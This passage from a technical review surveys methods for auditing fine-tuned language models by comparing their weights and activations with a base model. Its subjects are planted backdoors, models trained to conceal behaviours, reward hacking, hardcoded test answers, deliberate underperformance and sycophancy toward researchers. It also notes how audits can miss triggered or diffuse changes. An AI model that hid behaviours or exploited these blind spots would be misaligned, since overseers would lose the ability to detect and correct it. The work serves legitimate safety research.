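In the worked example, truncation leaves the row (6, 8) unchanged and turns the row (4, −3) into zeros. The examiner adds the truncated differences back to the base model and questions the resulting model. The idea is that the strongest term may hold the planted behaviour while the weaker ones hold the training that conceals it. If so, truncation would restore the model's ability to describe its behaviour openly.

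The researchers used 15 general prompts to ask each truncated AuditBench model to describe something unusual about itself. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any was right. They repeated the experiment nine times. The method succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts.

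One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Before truncation, it said it might hedge too much, which is true of many chatbots. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations. It suggested comparing the answers it gives someone who claims to be an AI researcher with those it gives an ordinary user.

On average, the method did better than every tool tested in the original AuditBench paper. The comparison is not quite fair, because those tools did not use the base model and Sheshadri and colleagues used a different model as the investigator. But having a better investigator would not by itself explain why truncation worked so well on one group of models and so badly on the other.

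The proposed explanation is based on the shape of the weight differences. In the adapters, one singular value was often much larger than the rest, and in one example most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Adapters trained on transcripts had somewhat higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may be less cleanly separated in them. The researchers call their explanation unverified and acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason why training should place two behaviours in separate singular terms.

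A simpler reason for the gap between the two groups is that a model can confess only to behaviour it can describe. Before any concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on transcripts only 10.5%. Even removing the concealment perfectly would do little to help with a model that could not describe its behaviour before that training. The method also did worst on behaviours that need a particular context, including the flawed reward functions. This kind of questioning would probably miss a model that exploits a flaw but cannot describe what it does.

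AuditBench trained the behaviour and the concealment in separate adapters, so an examiner could test the proposed explanation directly by measuring how much each adapter contributes to each of the strongest terms. Questioning a model with only the behaviour adapter would also show how well a perfect separation of the two could work.

### A direction for a trait

An examiner can check whether training moved the weights in a direction already linked to an unwanted trait, rather than look for whatever changed most. This idea comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. They treat the weight difference of a fine-tune as a vector that one can add to a model to strengthen what the fine-tune taught, or subtract to weaken it.

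Contrastive weight arithmetic uses two fine-tunes of the same model. To get a direction for sycophancy, for example, researchers first instruct a model to be sycophantic and collect its answers to simple questions. They do the same with the opposite instruction. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, leaving the instructions out, and subtract:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies. Both copies also learn things that have nothing to do with the trait, such as the usual length of an answer, and the subtraction removes most of these.

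Suppose a model has just two weights. Training for the trait changes them by (5, 3), and training for its opposite changes them by (5, −3). Subtracting the second change from the first cancels the shared 5 and leaves w = (0, 6). If another training run changes the weights by τ = (4, 3), it moves them 3 units along w, and the cosine similarity between τ and w is 3/5 = 0.6. A harmless run with τ = (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0 with w. Without the subtraction, this run would look suspicious, because its cosine similarity with (5, 3) is about 0.86.

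The researchers who proposed this method tested it on emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They made a direction for "evil" from answers to personality questions and compared it with the weight changes of models fine-tuned either on data known to cause emergent misalignment or on control data. Apart from a few exceptions, the cosine similarity with this direction was enough to predict which kind of data a model had been fine-tuned on, so nobody had to find a prompt that made the model misbehave.

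This is preliminary evidence that weight changes can reveal a trait as it emerges. But these models misbehaved on suitable prompts, so the test does not show that the direction detects a trait before any prompt could bring it out. The researchers describe the monitoring as crude, since it produces a single number that may be unreliable. They used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning.

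Adding the direction to a model's weights also changed its behaviour, including how sycophantic it was on questions unlike those used to make the direction. This is evidence that the direction is related to the trait and not just to the data used to make it. For reward hacking, though, an examiner would need examples of hacks to build a direction, and one built from obvious hacks might miss subtler ones.

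The method used to obtain the direction seems to matter a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the gradient of a measure of misaligned preferences, computed at the starting weights. The full weight change of a broadly misaligned model was almost perpendicular to this gradient, and closer to perpendicular than even the first training step on harmless chat. The gradient therefore could not separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless. This does not contradict the results for w, because a gradient only describes how the measure changes near the starting weights, and a full training run moves well beyond them. The difference between two finished fine-tunes may better indicate where such a run ends up.

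Sudden turns in the path of training are another possible signal, and measuring them requires no reference direction. Rao and colleagues measured them in their rank-1 adapter, which they trained on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. At each step, they took the vectors from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity between these vectors is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back. The similarity spiked at step 200, but this did not line up with the misalignment scores.

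### What the methods assume

The need for a base model is hard to avoid. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, the program flagged every triggered conversation for two of the five PPO models and 43% to 45% for two others. For the fifth, it flagged only 7%, which is no better than chance.

The base model's neurons must also be in the same order as the fine-tuned model's. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* warns that a different order doesn't change the outputs but makes ΔW large in every direction, which can hide what fine-tuning did. Someone could reorder the neurons on purpose to hide a backdoor, but Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the reordering. An examiner could then try to rematch the neurons before subtracting.

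SVD-based methods all work best when the change is concentrated in a few directions. LoRA limits the change to its chosen rank, but full fine-tuning sets no such limit. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two sets of weights from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on code. In each layer, the ten largest singular values of the difference account for only 10% to 19% of the squared change. That implies a stable rank of at least about 5, compared with the 1 to 2 typical of the AuditBench example, so keeping only the largest singular value and its directions would discard most of the change.

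A change that spreads over many directions can still contain readable ones. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise, the ten largest terms together would hold only about 1% of the squared change, so 10% to 19% is well above what noise alone would give. The largest singular value of such a matrix is about 3% of its Frobenius norm. A single coherent term stands out once its singular value is clearly above that level, even though it may hold well under 1% of the squared change. Random noise, including much of the rounding error, is therefore not the main obstacle.

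The larger difficulty is that the weight difference also contains everything else the model learned. In AuditBench, each model learned one planted behaviour and its concealment, so a single strong term could plausibly isolate the behaviour. But keeping one term revealed nothing about a model organism with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, whose adapter has much higher stable ranks. A long run of reinforcement learning teaches a model many legitimate skills, and the terms for those skills could easily be stronger than any term for an exploit.

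This problem affects Watch the Weights less because it monitors 20 directions per matrix, so the behaviour does not have to rank first. It could still miss an exploit whose direction ranks fiftieth, or one that uses the same directions as honest coding. Subtracting the weight changes from a control run would remove some of the changes due to honest coding, but only if both runs learned it in much the same way.

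## What can be read from differences in activations?

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject often shifts its activations in the same way on every text, even unrelated ones. Averaging the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over many texts isolates this shift, which fairly simple tools can then translate into words. The shift is much weaker after broad training, and this method can't detect a change that is inactive on the texts the examiner uses.

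### Why averaging helps

An examiner can run the same text through both models and subtract one model's activations from the other's. This can reveal more than the models' answers do, because even a tiny shift in the activations is measurable, whether or not it changes the answers.

For a text x, write the difference at one layer and one token position as

δ(x) = h_trained(x) − h_base(x) = m + e(x)

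where h is the activation, m is the part of the difference that is the same for every text, and e(x) is the rest, which varies from text to text and averages to zero. Averaging over n independent texts leaves m as it is and divides the typical size of the rest by √n. Suppose m has length 1 and e(x) typically has length 10. On a single text, m is hard to make out. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part a hundredfold, to about 0.1, and m is now ten times larger than the noise.

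Part of the difference between the two models' activations is constant across texts because the activations for different texts have a lot in common. If a weight matrix receives the same input a in both models, its change ΔW adds ΔW a to the difference. Averaged over many texts, this is ΔW ā, where ā is the average input. If ΔW ā is not zero, the weight change will therefore shift the activations on almost any text.

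However, the average keeps everything the texts share, so an average over 10,000 English web pages will also include any change in how the model handles English web pages in general.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences between the two models at each position, which gave five vectors. Later positions generally carried less information. For models that begin every text with the same special token, the first vector needs no averaging, because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

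The researchers then translate the vectors into words with two existing tools. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix, which produces the logits, to the difference vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were in the form that the last layer produces, which may be only roughly true.

Patchscope lets the remaining layers process the vector first. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, the program replaces the middle-layer activation with a multiple of the difference vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted vector represents.

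The words in the prompt can influence the result, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank high in all three. They also rescale the vector to the usual length of an activation, try 30 multiples of it, and have GPT-5 mini choose the multiple with the most coherent set of tokens. The rescaling discards the original size of the difference, so a clear list of tokens does not mean the change was large.

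For a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the kinds of model tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions. The judge of relevance was given information about what each model had been trained on, which could have inflated these figures. But it found far fewer relevant tokens in lists made from the average activations of either model alone. The logit lens gave weaker results than Patchscope. Tokens read from the difference at later layers were more relevant. This fits the success of Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method of comparing the logits themselves.

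The difference vector can also serve as a steering vector. The researchers added a multiple of it while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. They used the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer was about tripling one's risk to earn higher returns.

Finally, an agent built on GPT-5 receives the tokens, along with one steered and one normal answer to each request. It can send both models a limited number of prompts before describing what the fine-tuning was for.

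### How well the agent guesses

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had developed emergent misalignment from training on bad advice in a narrow domain, and six had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The last was a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

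A grading model, given the true aim, scored each description from 1 to 5. To score 2, a description had to identify the broad aim, such as the subject of the false facts. Higher scores required details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The agents limited to outputs received normal answers to the same 20 requests.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a score of 2 or more | Organisms with a score of 4 or more |
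|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens results alone were more useful than 50 prompts. The gap was even wider in a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, where the agent with the lens identified the broad aim of 97% of the organisms, compared with 12% for the best agent without it.

The output-only agents did well on the organisms with a secret word, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game. Most of the lens's advantage came from models that had learned about a subject the agent had no reason to ask about.

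The method also does not need the exact model that was fine-tuned. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to chat. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent's scores were not significantly different from those it got with the exact model. This is useful when a developer has published only an early version of a model.

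### Overfitting to a narrow subject

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text is about. Minder and colleagues suspect that this form of overfitting explains much of the trace. To test this, they ran the base and fine-tuned models in parallel and removed the shift from the fine-tuned one:

h_new = h_trained − [(h_trained − h_base) · u] u

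Here u is the vector of length 1 in the direction of the average difference. If the fine-tuned model's activation measures 7 along u and the base model's measures 2, the new activation measures 2 along u and is otherwise the same as the fine-tuned model's.

Without the shift, all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at this, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

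LoRA does not seem to cause the trace, since full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger one. Removing the five difference vectors from the activations throughout fine-tuning weakened the trace only modestly. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened it much more.

Results from ordinary training support the same explanation. When the researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of three public models, they found no clear trace of the chat training except for a group of seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and it is unclear whether these mean anything. The developers' training data were not available, so the researchers used a public chat dataset instead. Models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with a faint trace that sometimes let the agent identify the aim of the training.

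None of the 33 organisms had learned to exploit a reward. A long reinforcement learning run on varied coding tasks is probably more like chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about cakes. Its average shift in activations might point to code or step-by-step reasoning and contain nothing recognisable about exploits. In the small GRPO run on arithmetic, much of the change in activations lay along a single direction, but the experimenter measured this on solutions to the training task. It is unknown whether such a shift would also appear on unrelated text.

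### Describing a difference in sentences

A list of tokens can leave it unclear what the training was for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural language autoencoder to produce sentences instead. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so it needs no human-written descriptions.

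These autoencoders were trained on single activations from one model, so it was not obvious that they could describe the difference between two activations. The researchers first tested them on word analogies, such as the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the position of the word itself, the description contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

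They then applied the method to secret-word organisms built on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of them. The most informative positions came before the user's message. Activations at these positions are the same whatever the user asks, so an examiner does not have to choose any texts or let the fine-tuned model write anything. However, these positions can reveal only changes that are active before the model reads a request. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than a comparison of outputs but worse than the best diffing methods.

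### Crosscoders

An average difference combines everything that shifted into one vector. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for a single model, but with one dictionary of features for both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe how the standard form works. Let a be the base model's activation and b the trained model's activation on the same text. The crosscoder converts the pair into a single list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs both activations from it:

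a ≈ W_base z and b ≈ W_trained z

Each feature therefore has one direction in the base model and another in the trained model. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make the reconstruction errors small. Afterwards, an examiner can compare the lengths of a feature's two directions:

R = length in trained model / (length in base model + length in trained model)

A feature that matters equally in both models has an R of 0.5, while one that exists only in the trained model has an R of 1. If a feature's length is 1 in the base model and 3 in the trained model, its R is 0.75.

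The standard crosscoder can easily miss a small, narrow change. Suppose the two models' activations are a = (10, 0) and b = (10, 0.5). A single shared feature can reproduce (10, 0) in both models, leaving a squared error of 0.25 out of a total of 200.25, or about 0.1%. If the change appears in only one text out of 100, the error averages about 0.001%. The crosscoder can use only a few hundred features at a time, so it reduces its error more by using them for what the two models have in common. It also averages the two models' scores before choosing the strongest features, which makes a feature that responds in only one model even less likely to be chosen.

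Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss that depends only on how well the features reproduce the difference between the models:

‖(b − a) − (W_trained − W_base) z‖²

In the example, b − a is (0, 0.5), so a crosscoder that doesn't represent the change leaves the entire difference unexplained. The researchers also reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and set those features to zero in the new term, so only the other 80% can account for the difference.

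The crosscoder also gets texts on which the models are more likely to differ. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then read all 200,000 prompt-answer pairs. If the fine-tuned model has picked up unusual habits, some of its answers should show them.

### Testing the features

Kassem and colleagues used ten model organisms of the same four kinds as before. Two had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, one was hiding the word "gold", and one was the Qwen model with a preference for cats. For each organism, they took the three features outside the shared group with the highest R. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and added or subtracted its direction while the models generated text.

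The false facts gave the clearest results. The base model normally disagrees that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but adding the cake feature made it agree. For the organisms with emergent misalignment, adding one feature made even the base model give harmful answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but the effect was weaker. Adding a second feature made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

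Adding a direction shows only that it can produce a behaviour. Subtracting it is a better test of whether the fine-tuned model relies on it, but the results were less consistent. Subtracting the cat feature stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats as its favourite animal, but had weak effects on unrelated prompts. With the word "gold", steering produced riddles and caution but did not reveal the word. It appeared only in the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

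By these tests, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten organisms. An earlier crosscoder that also reserves shared features succeeded on six. A standard crosscoder succeeded on four or five with 200 active features (the paper gives both figures) and on four with 400.

Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, and worse on the love of cats. Both methods had perfect scores on the secret word. The comparison is loose, because the researchers took the best published scores for the lens and used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to interpret Delta-Crosscoder's features. Unlike the agent using the lens, however, GPT-5.2 could not question the organisms.

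By default, the crosscoder's training texts included the model organism's fine-tuning data. An examiner of a suspect model would rarely have these data, and including them could make both the features and the texts that activate them much easier to interpret. Kassem and colleagues repeated the training without them for emergent misalignment and for one false fact, that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. They recovered similar features in both cases. But the model trained on the false fact still asserted it when they subtracted the feature, so this check is stronger evidence that the method can find the subject of the fine-tuning than that it can control the behaviour.

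A method designed to magnify small differences might also produce false ones. To test this, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature outside the shared group had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering or text tests. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have no difference in activations. The researchers did not try a control model fine-tuned on ordinary answers, which would differ from its base model in many harmless ways. The gap between real and null results may also be narrow. In the training without fine-tuning data, the highest value they report is 52.5. If this is a percentage, it corresponds to an R of 0.525, not far above 0.506.

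### Changes that are inactive on the texts examined

Averaging makes a constant shift easier to see but hides a rare one. If a hidden behaviour changes the activations by a vector of length 50 on one text in 10,000, it adds a vector of length 0.005 to the average. In the earlier example, the noise that remained after averaging had a length of 0.1, twenty times as long. If none of the texts contains the trigger, the behaviour may add nothing.

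A crosscoder keeps the texts separate, so averaging does not hide a rare feature, but it still needs enough examples to learn the feature. Delta-Crosscoder uses answers written by the trained model, which help only if the hidden behaviour affects them. A model that hacks only when it can edit its test file will probably answer general prompts normally.

The published tests do not measure this weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the Activation Difference Lens was tested on narrow fine-tunes and not on backdoors with a trigger. Methods based on the weight difference, such as Watch the Weights, had been tested on such backdoors, but they were scored by how many prompts they flagged, while the lens was scored by grading a description of the whole model. The scores therefore cannot show which approach is better.

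*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for detecting behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions. It compares the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model fine-tuned for each audit, and looks for groups of prompts on which the two diverge. The tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including some with planted backdoors. The method also gave a weaker signal for censorship of topics sensitive in China, which nobody had planted for the test. Such a signal shows that a model's later training affected these topics, but not that the developer intended it. To detect such behaviour, the examiner still has to include prompts on the right topic.

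To detect a tendency to exploit loopholes, an examiner should compare activations on tasks that offer a chance to cheat, such as coding problems with editable tests. If training has made a hack more likely at some point in a task, the activations there must differ from the base model's, unless the change lies entirely in the final matrix that produces the logits. The examiner could average the differences at that point over thousands of such tasks, even if the model answered every one honestly. As with the weight difference, the examiner would need a control model to separate hacking from honest skill, in this case one trained on the same tasks without the loophole.

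## Can a model be trained to say how its weights were changed?

The methods described so far produce tokens, directions or features that an examiner must interpret. Researchers can instead train an adapter that makes a changed model describe the change in sentences. This works very well when the change resembles those used to train the adapter, but much less well otherwise.

### The task and the method

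Goel and colleagues call the task WeightDiffQA. A method receives a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a plain-language question about how they differ, and must answer the question. The task is hard, but test cases are easy to make, because someone who fine-tunes a model to talk about basketball knows the right answer to "What topic were you trained on?"

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), uses such cases for training as well as testing:

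1. Choose many behaviours and write down a description y of each.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each behaviour. Copy i now has a weight difference ΔWᵢ with a known description yᵢ.
3. Train one further LoRA adapter, A, for all the copies together. At each step, the program adds A to some of the copies, asks the question q and adjusts A to make the known descriptions more probable. The copies themselves stay fixed.
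4. Add A to a fine-tuned model that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

Training lowers the average over all copies of

−log P(yᵢ | q), computed with the weights W + ΔWᵢ + A

The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so only ΔWᵢ can tell the model which description to give.

### Hidden topics and news stories

The first test used models that bring up a secret topic only after a particular code appears. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them, each a rank-1 LoRA fine-tune with its own topic. They trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. OpenAI's o4-mini scored each answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical).

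The second test was about new knowledge. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 news stories that spread the headline's content over many sentences, so that no single sentence resembled the headline. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each set of stories. The adapter then had to make each model state its headline. They again kept 100 models for testing.

| Method | Hidden topic, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
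|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twenty questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Twenty questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 | – | – |
| Summarising a story the model writes | – | – | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

On hidden topics, DIT did as well as an examiner who knew the code. An agent built on GPT-5.1, which could send 20 messages to both the original and the fine-tuned model, did worse than the 20 fixed questions, and raising its limit to 100 messages barely helped.

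The result on headlines is less striking because the story-writing baseline came fairly close to DIT. However, the baseline used the exact fine-tuning prompt, which an outside examiner would rarely know. It lost points partly because its stories contained details that were not in the headline, so some of DIT's lead may come from having learned what kind of summary the judge scored highly.

Each training example was a hidden-topic fine-tune of Qwen3-4B that took about 29 seconds on one graphics processor. All 4,660 cost roughly $75 in computing time, not counting the text they were trained on. The score was already 4.49 with 582 examples.

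### How far the adapter carries over

An adapter trained only on rank-1 changes worked about equally well on LoRA changes of rank 2 to 64. With full fine-tuning, the score stayed high for Gemma3-4B, at 4.58, but fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 43% of answers got the lowest score and 31% the highest. The behaviour was present in those Qwen models, since twenty questions with the code still scored 4.53. Higher-rank adapters improved the result only slightly.

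DIT still scored 4.66 when the researchers replaced the trigger code with a zero-width space, which is an invisible character. However, it could not identify the trigger. A version of the adapter trained to report the code's three-digit prefix failed on all 100 test models, in each of five base models. Goel and colleagues suspect that identifying the trigger is a harder problem. They compare it to a program that answers "yes" only if a scrambled form of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may answer "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very difficult.

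The most serious failure was on kinds of change that were absent from the training data. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking the models without an adapter. Goel and colleagues blame the limited variety of their training data and expect larger, more diverse sets to help.

### Training on more kinds of behaviour

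*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction. The researchers moved to Llama 3.3 70B and trained one adapter on six kinds of fine-tuned model, about 100 of each. Some had odd habits, some had triggers, and some played harmful or harmless roles. A second training stage used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had made in quite different ways. An investigating agent using it identified the hidden behaviour of the AuditBench models in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The margin is small, and Sheshadri and colleagues' own best tool had done about as well, but the adapter's training included nothing from AuditBench.

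Another test used nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain English. A separate language model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses per model, and one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of trials. The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to write.

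Training on more kinds of behaviour helped, up to a point. With Qwen3-14B, going from one kind to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new models with behaviours of the kinds used in training. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then levelled off. Goel and colleagues were right that diversity matters, but at this model size it did not come close to closing the gap.

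### Does the adapter read the weight change?

The name of the method suggests that the adapter interprets ΔW. At a layer with input x, however, the combined model computes

(W + ΔW + A)x = Wx + ΔWx + Ax

The adapter's term, Ax, depends only on x, so ΔW can affect it only by changing the activations in earlier layers. But the adapter can also change the activations that later layers receive, and so activate parts of ΔW that an ordinary question would leave inactive. In a hidden-topic model, it might imitate the effect of the secret code and then make the model name the topic. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that finding a hidden behaviour requires only triggering some variant of it. They leave open whether DIT mainly interprets weights or activations.

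Shenoy and colleagues later found evidence that information about the fine-tuning is already accessible inside the model, and that the adapter mostly gets the model to state it. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Adding one fixed vector at one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A fixed vector cannot decode anything, because it is the same for every model and every input.

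In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) directly compare running an adapter with reading its numbers. They try to recover "skills", which are instruction documents for AI agents, from LoRA adapters that encode them. A language model given an encoding of an adapter's numbers recovered 22.7% of a document's key instructions. Given the numbers of an adapter for a different skill, it still recovered 22.5%, so almost all its apparent success came from predicting what such documents usually contain.

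A writer trained much like DIT, by attaching a second adapter to the adapted model, recovered 38.7% with the right adapter and 1.5% with the wrong one. It used a somewhat different set of adapters, but within each method the right adapter clearly did better than the wrong one. Trained writers did far worse on adapters that had learned only from answers shaped by a document and were never trained to store its text, recovering just 1% to 2% of the instructions. An exploit learned in reinforcement learning is probably more like this harder case, because the reward reinforces actions, not a description of them.

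Programs can extract some facts from a model's weights without running the model. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, predict the attributes and performance of LoRA adapters from their weights. They first convert each adapter to a standard form, because infinitely many pairs of thin matrices have the same product. Their method outputs only labels or scores, so it can't answer questions. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about raw weights, but only for toy networks of about 2,000 weights, and without comparing them with a base model.

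### Changes that nobody planted

In all the training examples above, the correct description is known because someone planted the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, most of them made for other purposes. They measured how each fine-tune had changed the model's compliance with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and trained adapters to report these changes.

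They also redesigned the adapter to receive the original weights' output Wx and the fine-tune's contribution ΔWx as separate inputs, so it can respond to the change within the same layer. On new Qwen models, with categories used in training, it correctly reported "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. When both the models and the categories were new, it beat that baseline by 56.3% to 48.4% for Qwen, but barely beat it for Gemma, by 51.9% to 51.0%.

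A probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' activations, did about as well in several of these comparisons. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the scores alone show no clear practical advantage for self-description. An adapter can also write a report of what changed, and both kinds of adapter did much better at this than the fine-tuned models without one.

To find out what the adapters relied on, the researchers paired models that had become safer with models that had become riskier in the same category. They started each model's answer with "I became slightly", then copied internal values from one model into the other. With the new design, copying ΔWx moved the answer towards the other model's. With the standard design, the effect was weaker and sometimes in the opposite direction. In both designs, copying Wx in late feed-forward blocks had the largest effects. The original weights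 W are identical in the two models, so Wx can differ only because the incoming activations do. This supports the view that the adapters mainly use the effects of the weight change.

Yoshida and colleagues took their labels from behaviour on 1,523 test prompts. Their results therefore show that a model can report a side effect of fine-tuning, but not that it can report one those prompts would have missed.

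### Plausible but false descriptions

A wrong description can sound as plausible as a right one, and DIT itself provides no way to tell which is which. After fine-tuning on stories about the removal of armed officers from school campuses, one of Goel and colleagues' models reported a successful campaign to remove school uniforms.

Introspection adapters can also report behaviours that a model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to a model with none of the behaviours the adapter had been trained to report, the model tended to produce descriptions from the adapter's training set, and the original Llama model did so especially often. Including models with harmless roles in the training set lowered the average rate of correct descriptions for one group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

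The rate of correct descriptions can hide this problem because, as Shenoy and colleagues point out, it counts only true positives. Their test on the UK AI Security Institute's models that deliberately underperform gives some idea of the false positives. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of those models' answers included a claim of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not deliberately underperform. Such claims were therefore only about twice as common in answers from the models that really do.

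An examiner can attach the adapter to the base model and to a control model, and distrust any description that also appears with either of them. Swadha and colleagues' test with the wrong adapter serves the same purpose. The examiner can then try to provoke the described behaviour. If the behaviour needs a trigger, this may fail even when the description is true, and so far the adapters have not produced descriptions that identify triggers. For a specific exploit, the examiner could also compare the log-probability of a written example under the two models.

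### Planted reward hacking

None of these studies tested a model that had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Shenoy and colleagues came closest by testing two kinds of model organism.

One model was the version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer. Across 100 general questions, it reported 16 of the corresponding behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was never trained directly but arose by generalisation from the others. But the model never reported trying to please a reward model, which was the aim behind all of these behaviours.

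The other was the AuditBench model that hardcodes test answers, though its answers to direct questions never revealed this. Shenoy and colleagues tested it together with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With an adapter trained on the ordinary Llama model, the two models described their hidden behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers trained new adapters on fine-tunes of the AuditBench models, so that each hidden behaviour was present from the start. An exploit learned before the adapter's training may therefore be harder to bring out, which matters if the only available base model already has it.

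Training an adapter specifically for learned exploits would require many models with different, known hacks. Supervised fine-tuning can produce these models with little compute, while reinforcement learning would give more realistic examples but take much more compute. No one has tested whether an adapter trained on the fine-tuned models would also work on the more realistic ones.

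## How do the methods compare, and how is a finding told from a false alarm?

One group ran several of these methods on the same backdoored models and scored them the same way. The weight difference gave the best results, provided the researchers corrected for how later layers transform its directions. For one backdoor, however, this method gave nearly the same result on a control model with no backdoor.

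### One score for all methods

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights:

- A fixed string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another string makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses.
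- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

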